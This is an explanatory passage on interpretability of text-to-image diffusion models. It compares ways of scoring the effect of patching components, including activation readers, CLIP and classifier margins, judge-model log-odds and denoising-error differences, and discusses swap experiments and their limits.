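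A very large gradient can correctly describe the effect of a tiny change and still poorly predict the effect of swapping a component's whole output, which is a large change.

Memory is another obstacle, because the backward pass needs the activations from every step. In a video model, *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) used 56 GB to backpropagate through one step and 75 GB for four. Recomputing activations instead of storing them saves memory but takes longer.

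In fine-tuning, researchers can backpropagate through only the last few steps, because the same weights operate at every step and an update based on the last one also changes the earlier ones. This does not work for locating a component's effect at step 6, because a gradient that stops four steps from the end does not reach that step. Reading the activations at step 6 keeps the whole calculation within one pass through the generator.

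### Swapping the top-ranked components

To test the scores, Yamamoto and colleagues took 16 new prompt pairs for each attribute. They ran one prompt of each pair and, at all 28 steps, replaced the outputs of the k highest-scoring components with those from the other prompt's run. GPT-5.6 Luna then chose which of the two attribute values the finished picture showed. In a separate call, it checked whether the picture was broken, and broken pictures counted as failures. Many of the experiments that used classifiers or CLIPScore did not check for broken pictures.

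The comparison method computed gradients the same way, but through a vision-language model applied to the estimated final image at step 6. The random selection consisted of components of the same kinds from outside the reader's top 64.

| Components swapped | Random | Vision-language model | Activation reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.562 |
| 8 | 0.087 | 0.388 | 0.650 |
| 16 | 0.087 | 0.588 | 0.812 |
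| 32 | 0.125 | 0.600 | 0.863 |

Each figure is an average over 80 pictures. With four components, the reader's lead over the vision-language model is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reader's top 32 components are only 2.3% of the total, yet swapping them changed the attribute in most pictures.

The average hides large differences between attributes. These are the results for 16 components:

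| Attribute | Random | Vision-language model | Activation reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render style | 0.312 | 0.188 | 0.875 |
| Saturation | 0.000 | 0.688 | 0.750 |
| Main subject | 0.062 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Wetness | 0.062 | 0.312 | 0.688 |
| Door color | 0.000 | 0.938 | 0.938 |

The reader's lead over the vision-language model comes almost entirely from render style and wetness. For render style, the vision-language model picked components no better than chance. A likely reason for the lead is that brushstrokes and wet surfaces don't show in the blurred estimate at step 6, while a patch of red or blue does. For the main subject and door color, the ready-made vision-language model did as well as the reader, which took nine days to train.

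### Do the components control the attribute or the whole picture?

The success rate doesn't measure what else changed in the image. In the sample pictures, the result resembles the other run's picture in more than the attribute. The MLP in block 0 also scored high for every attribute and at every step tested. Replacing such a component's output for the whole run may carry over much of the other picture, including the attribute. Measuring the image distance outside the door would help show whether the replacement changed mainly the attribute or much of the picture.

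Yamamoto and colleagues tested this another way. They trained a small set of extra weights on only eight components, using the reader's answers as the training signal, and compared three choices of components. The table shows the success rates, with 200 pictures per row.

| Change | Random | Top 8 for main subject | Top 8 for the target attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door to blue | 0.095 | 0.245 | 0.330 |
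| Dry to wet | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.120 |
| Vivid to grayscale | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| Photograph to oil painting | 0.190 | 0.275 | 0.595 |

The grayscale and oil-painting results are good evidence that some components matter especially for those attributes. For doors and wetness, the difference between the last two columns is just under two standard errors. The test also depends on the reader both to select the components and to guide the training.

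Neither test checks the individual scores. Patching perhaps 100 components with high, medium and low scores, one at a time, would show how well the estimates predict real effects. This would take only a small fraction of the 110,000 runs.

### What the reader can miss

The reader measures activations at one step, and later steps can undo the effect it finds. A patch might make "blue" much more likely at step 6, but the remaining steps might turn the door red again. Someone who used M alone would count that patch as a success. Yamamoto and colleagues avoided this problem in the swap test by judging finished pictures.

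A weak reading is also ambiguous, because either the activations don't contain the information or the reader can't extract it. Color was among the categories in which accuracy improved most between steps 6 and 21, so a flat reading for color at step 6 is poor evidence that a component has no effect on color. The readers worked best near the step they were trained on, and they were trained only on activations from normal runs. A patch can produce activations unlike any of these, but the reader will still assign a likelihood to both answers.

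All the results come from one generator, with one training run per reader, so it isn't clear how much the ranking of components would change after retraining. Yamamoto and colleagues didn't check their judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, against people. The same model also wrote the reader's training answers. On the reader's answers, it agreed with Gemini 3.8 Flash more than 90% of the time, which is some reassurance, but that check didn't cover the swapped pictures.

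### Logit differences from outside scorers

Three other substitutes work on the finished picture x. Each is a logit difference or log-odds, but from a network outside the generator:

- CLIP: s · [cos(x, new caption) − cos(x, old caption)]
- Classifier: logit of the new category − logit of the old category
- Judge model: log P(yes | x, question) − log P(no | x, question)

The yes/no log-odds avoid some of the problems with a judge's probabilities. If the probability that a car is blue rises from 0.03 to 0.90, the log-odds rise from −3.5 to 2.2, an effect of 5.7. If a judge's general tendency to say yes adds 2 to the log-odds for every picture, it cancels when the experimenter subtracts the log-odds before the patch, but a tendency that depends on the scene doesn't cancel.

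The question "Is the car blue?" contrasts yes with no, rather than blue with red. A ruined picture should therefore fail this question, as it would fail a detector, but it can still be counted as a successful removal. To contrast two colors, an experimenter can ask "What color is the car?" and subtract the log-likelihood of "red" from that of "blue", as the activation reader does.

The formula can't compensate for an unclear image. In a steering experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues trained weights to raise the likelihood of desired answers relative to undesired ones, such as "yes" over "no". When the answers came from a vision-language model given the blurred estimate at step 6, at most 3% of the pictures became ink drawings, anime or pencil sketches, however much the picture was allowed to change.

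Outside scorers also respond to image features other than the attribute. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that a classifier would label its bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures. A patch with the same effect would produce a large margin for "cat" even though the image showed a different animal. Vision-language models may have a similar weakness. Kumar S and colleagues extended their patching test from CLIP to six such models, and the correlation between an image token's effect and its overlap with the named object was between −0.02 and 0.09.

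### The generator's own denoising error

A diffusion model can also score a picture itself. The experimenter adds noise to the finished picture and has the generator predict that noise twice, once with each prompt. If the picture shows a blue car, the prompt "a blue car" should help more than "a red car". The readout is

D(x) = average of [ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, old prompt)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, new prompt)‖² ]

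where ε is the added noise, x_t is the noisy picture, ε_θ is the prediction, and the average covers many noise samples and noise levels. D is positive when the new prompt gives the smaller error.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used this error to classify pictures. The error is closely related to a bound on the log-likelihood of the picture given the prompt, so D serves as a log-likelihood difference. They weighted all noise levels equally because this improved accuracy, but equal weighting makes e^D an unreliable estimate of the odds. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) proposed the same approach with unequal weights.

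Both prompts must share the same noise. The table gives invented errors for a picture of a blue car:

| Noise sample | Error with "a red car" | Error with "a blue car" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.201 | 0.199 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.172 | 0.003 |
| Mean | 0.159 | 0.156 | 0.003 |

The errors vary much more between noise samples than between prompts. Using the same noise samples for every prompt therefore reduces the standard error of the 0.003 difference from about 0.026 to 0.0004. Li and colleagues found that without shared noise, even thousands of samples weren't enough to tell classes apart reliably.

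Sharing reduces the computation needed but doesn't eliminate it. Li and colleagues used 250 samples for each of the leading candidates. At that rate, scoring one image against two prompts takes 500 passes through the network, while generating it in 28 steps with guidance takes 56. CLIP needs a single pass through its image encoder.

With this extra computation, the method handles binding somewhat better than CLIP. On Winoground's text score, where chance is 25%, Li and colleagues' method reached 38.5% with Stable Diffusion 2, while OpenCLIP, which uses the same text encoder, reached 33.0%. VQAScore with a recent judge model scores more than twice as high.

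The choice of noise level matters too. To illustrate this in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) added noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion 3 Medium denoise it with a right or wrong caption. With little noise, the picture hardly changed with either caption. When the picture was almost entirely noise, the model drew a new one. The caption changed the relevant objects and left the rest recognizable only at intermediate noise levels.

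Jeong and colleagues also found that the models classified their own pictures much better than those from other versions of Stable Diffusion. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, accuracy fell by as much as 38 percentage points on pictures of two objects. This suggests that the method may work better on normal clean and corrupted runs, which the same model generated, than on patched pictures, which may differ from the model's usual output as much as another model's pictures do. Using a small labeled set to weight the noise levels helped considerably, but the experimenter would need such a set for each task.

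The error is computed over the whole image, so a small object can have little influence on it. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, found that diffusion classifiers relied on backgrounds and large objects much more than OpenCLIP did. They confused the colors of two fruits or vegetables less often than OpenCLIP, but still chose the other object's color 64% of the time and the right one only 21%. For materials, they scored 7.9% and OpenCLIP 25.9%, which contradicts Fathi and colleagues' claim that diffusion classifiers bound attributes more accurately in all five additional categories. Averaging the error only over the part of the latent that contains the object might reduce the background's influence.

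In a patching experiment, the unpatched generator should score the image. If the patch stays in place during scoring, D changes both because the image is different and because the network scoring it is different.

Denoising predictions can also provide gradients without a long chain of steps. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, scored individual weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by

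score_i = w_i · ∂J/∂w_i

which estimates how much J would fall if weight w_i were zero. To erase a concept, they let J be the squared difference between the noise predictions with the concept's name and with a base prompt, such as an empty one. Setting the highest-scoring weights to zero reduced the share of chain-saw pictures that a classifier recognized from 69% to 0%. Accuracy on other classes fell from 79% to 69%, so the weights weren't specific to chain saws. This J shows only how much the name changes the prediction, not in what way.

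They avoided the ordinary training error for erasure because earlier work had found it less effective. Its gradients are also noisy, and *Concept-TRAK* (2025) notes that they need extensive averaging because both the added noise and the noisy picture vary from sample to sample.

### One car, five readouts

Suppose a patch is meant to turn a red car blue. The table gives invented readouts before the patch and for three possible outcomes. In the last outcome, the activations at step 6 indicate a blue car, but later steps turn it red again.

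| Readout | Before | Car turns blue | Picture ruined | Change undone later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP difference, times 100 | −6.0 | 5.0 | −0.5 | −6.0 |
| Classifier margin | −5.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | −5.0 |
| Yes/no log-odds, "Is the car blue?" | −3.5 | 2.2 | −4.0 | −3.5 |
| Denoising-error difference | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Activation reader at step 6 | −4.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

For the ruined picture, every readout except the yes/no log-odds shows at least half the effect of a real success. Only the activation reader shows a large effect when the finished car is still red. That would be an error in measuring what the patch did to the picture, but it is useful for testing whether a component carries color at step 6, which the other four readouts can't show.

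None of the five has all four properties of the logit difference:

| Readout | Needs no second network | Contrasts two answers | Additive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP difference | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Classifier margin | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes/no log-odds | No | Yes against no | No | Yes |
| Denoising-error difference | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but noisy |
| Activation reader | No | Yes | Perhaps roughly, within one step | Yes |

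Additivity is the hardest property to reproduce, mainly because of the denoising steps after the patch. The activation reader avoids those steps, and the generator's blocks add their outputs to a running sum, much as a language model's do. But the effects of most components still pass through later blocks, a convolutional network and an 8-billion-parameter language model before reaching the answer. An experimenter can test additivity by patching two components separately and then together. If the effects are 1.0 and 1.5 separately but 1.6 together, the components partly duplicate each other or the readout is leveling off, and adding their scores would overstate their combined effect.
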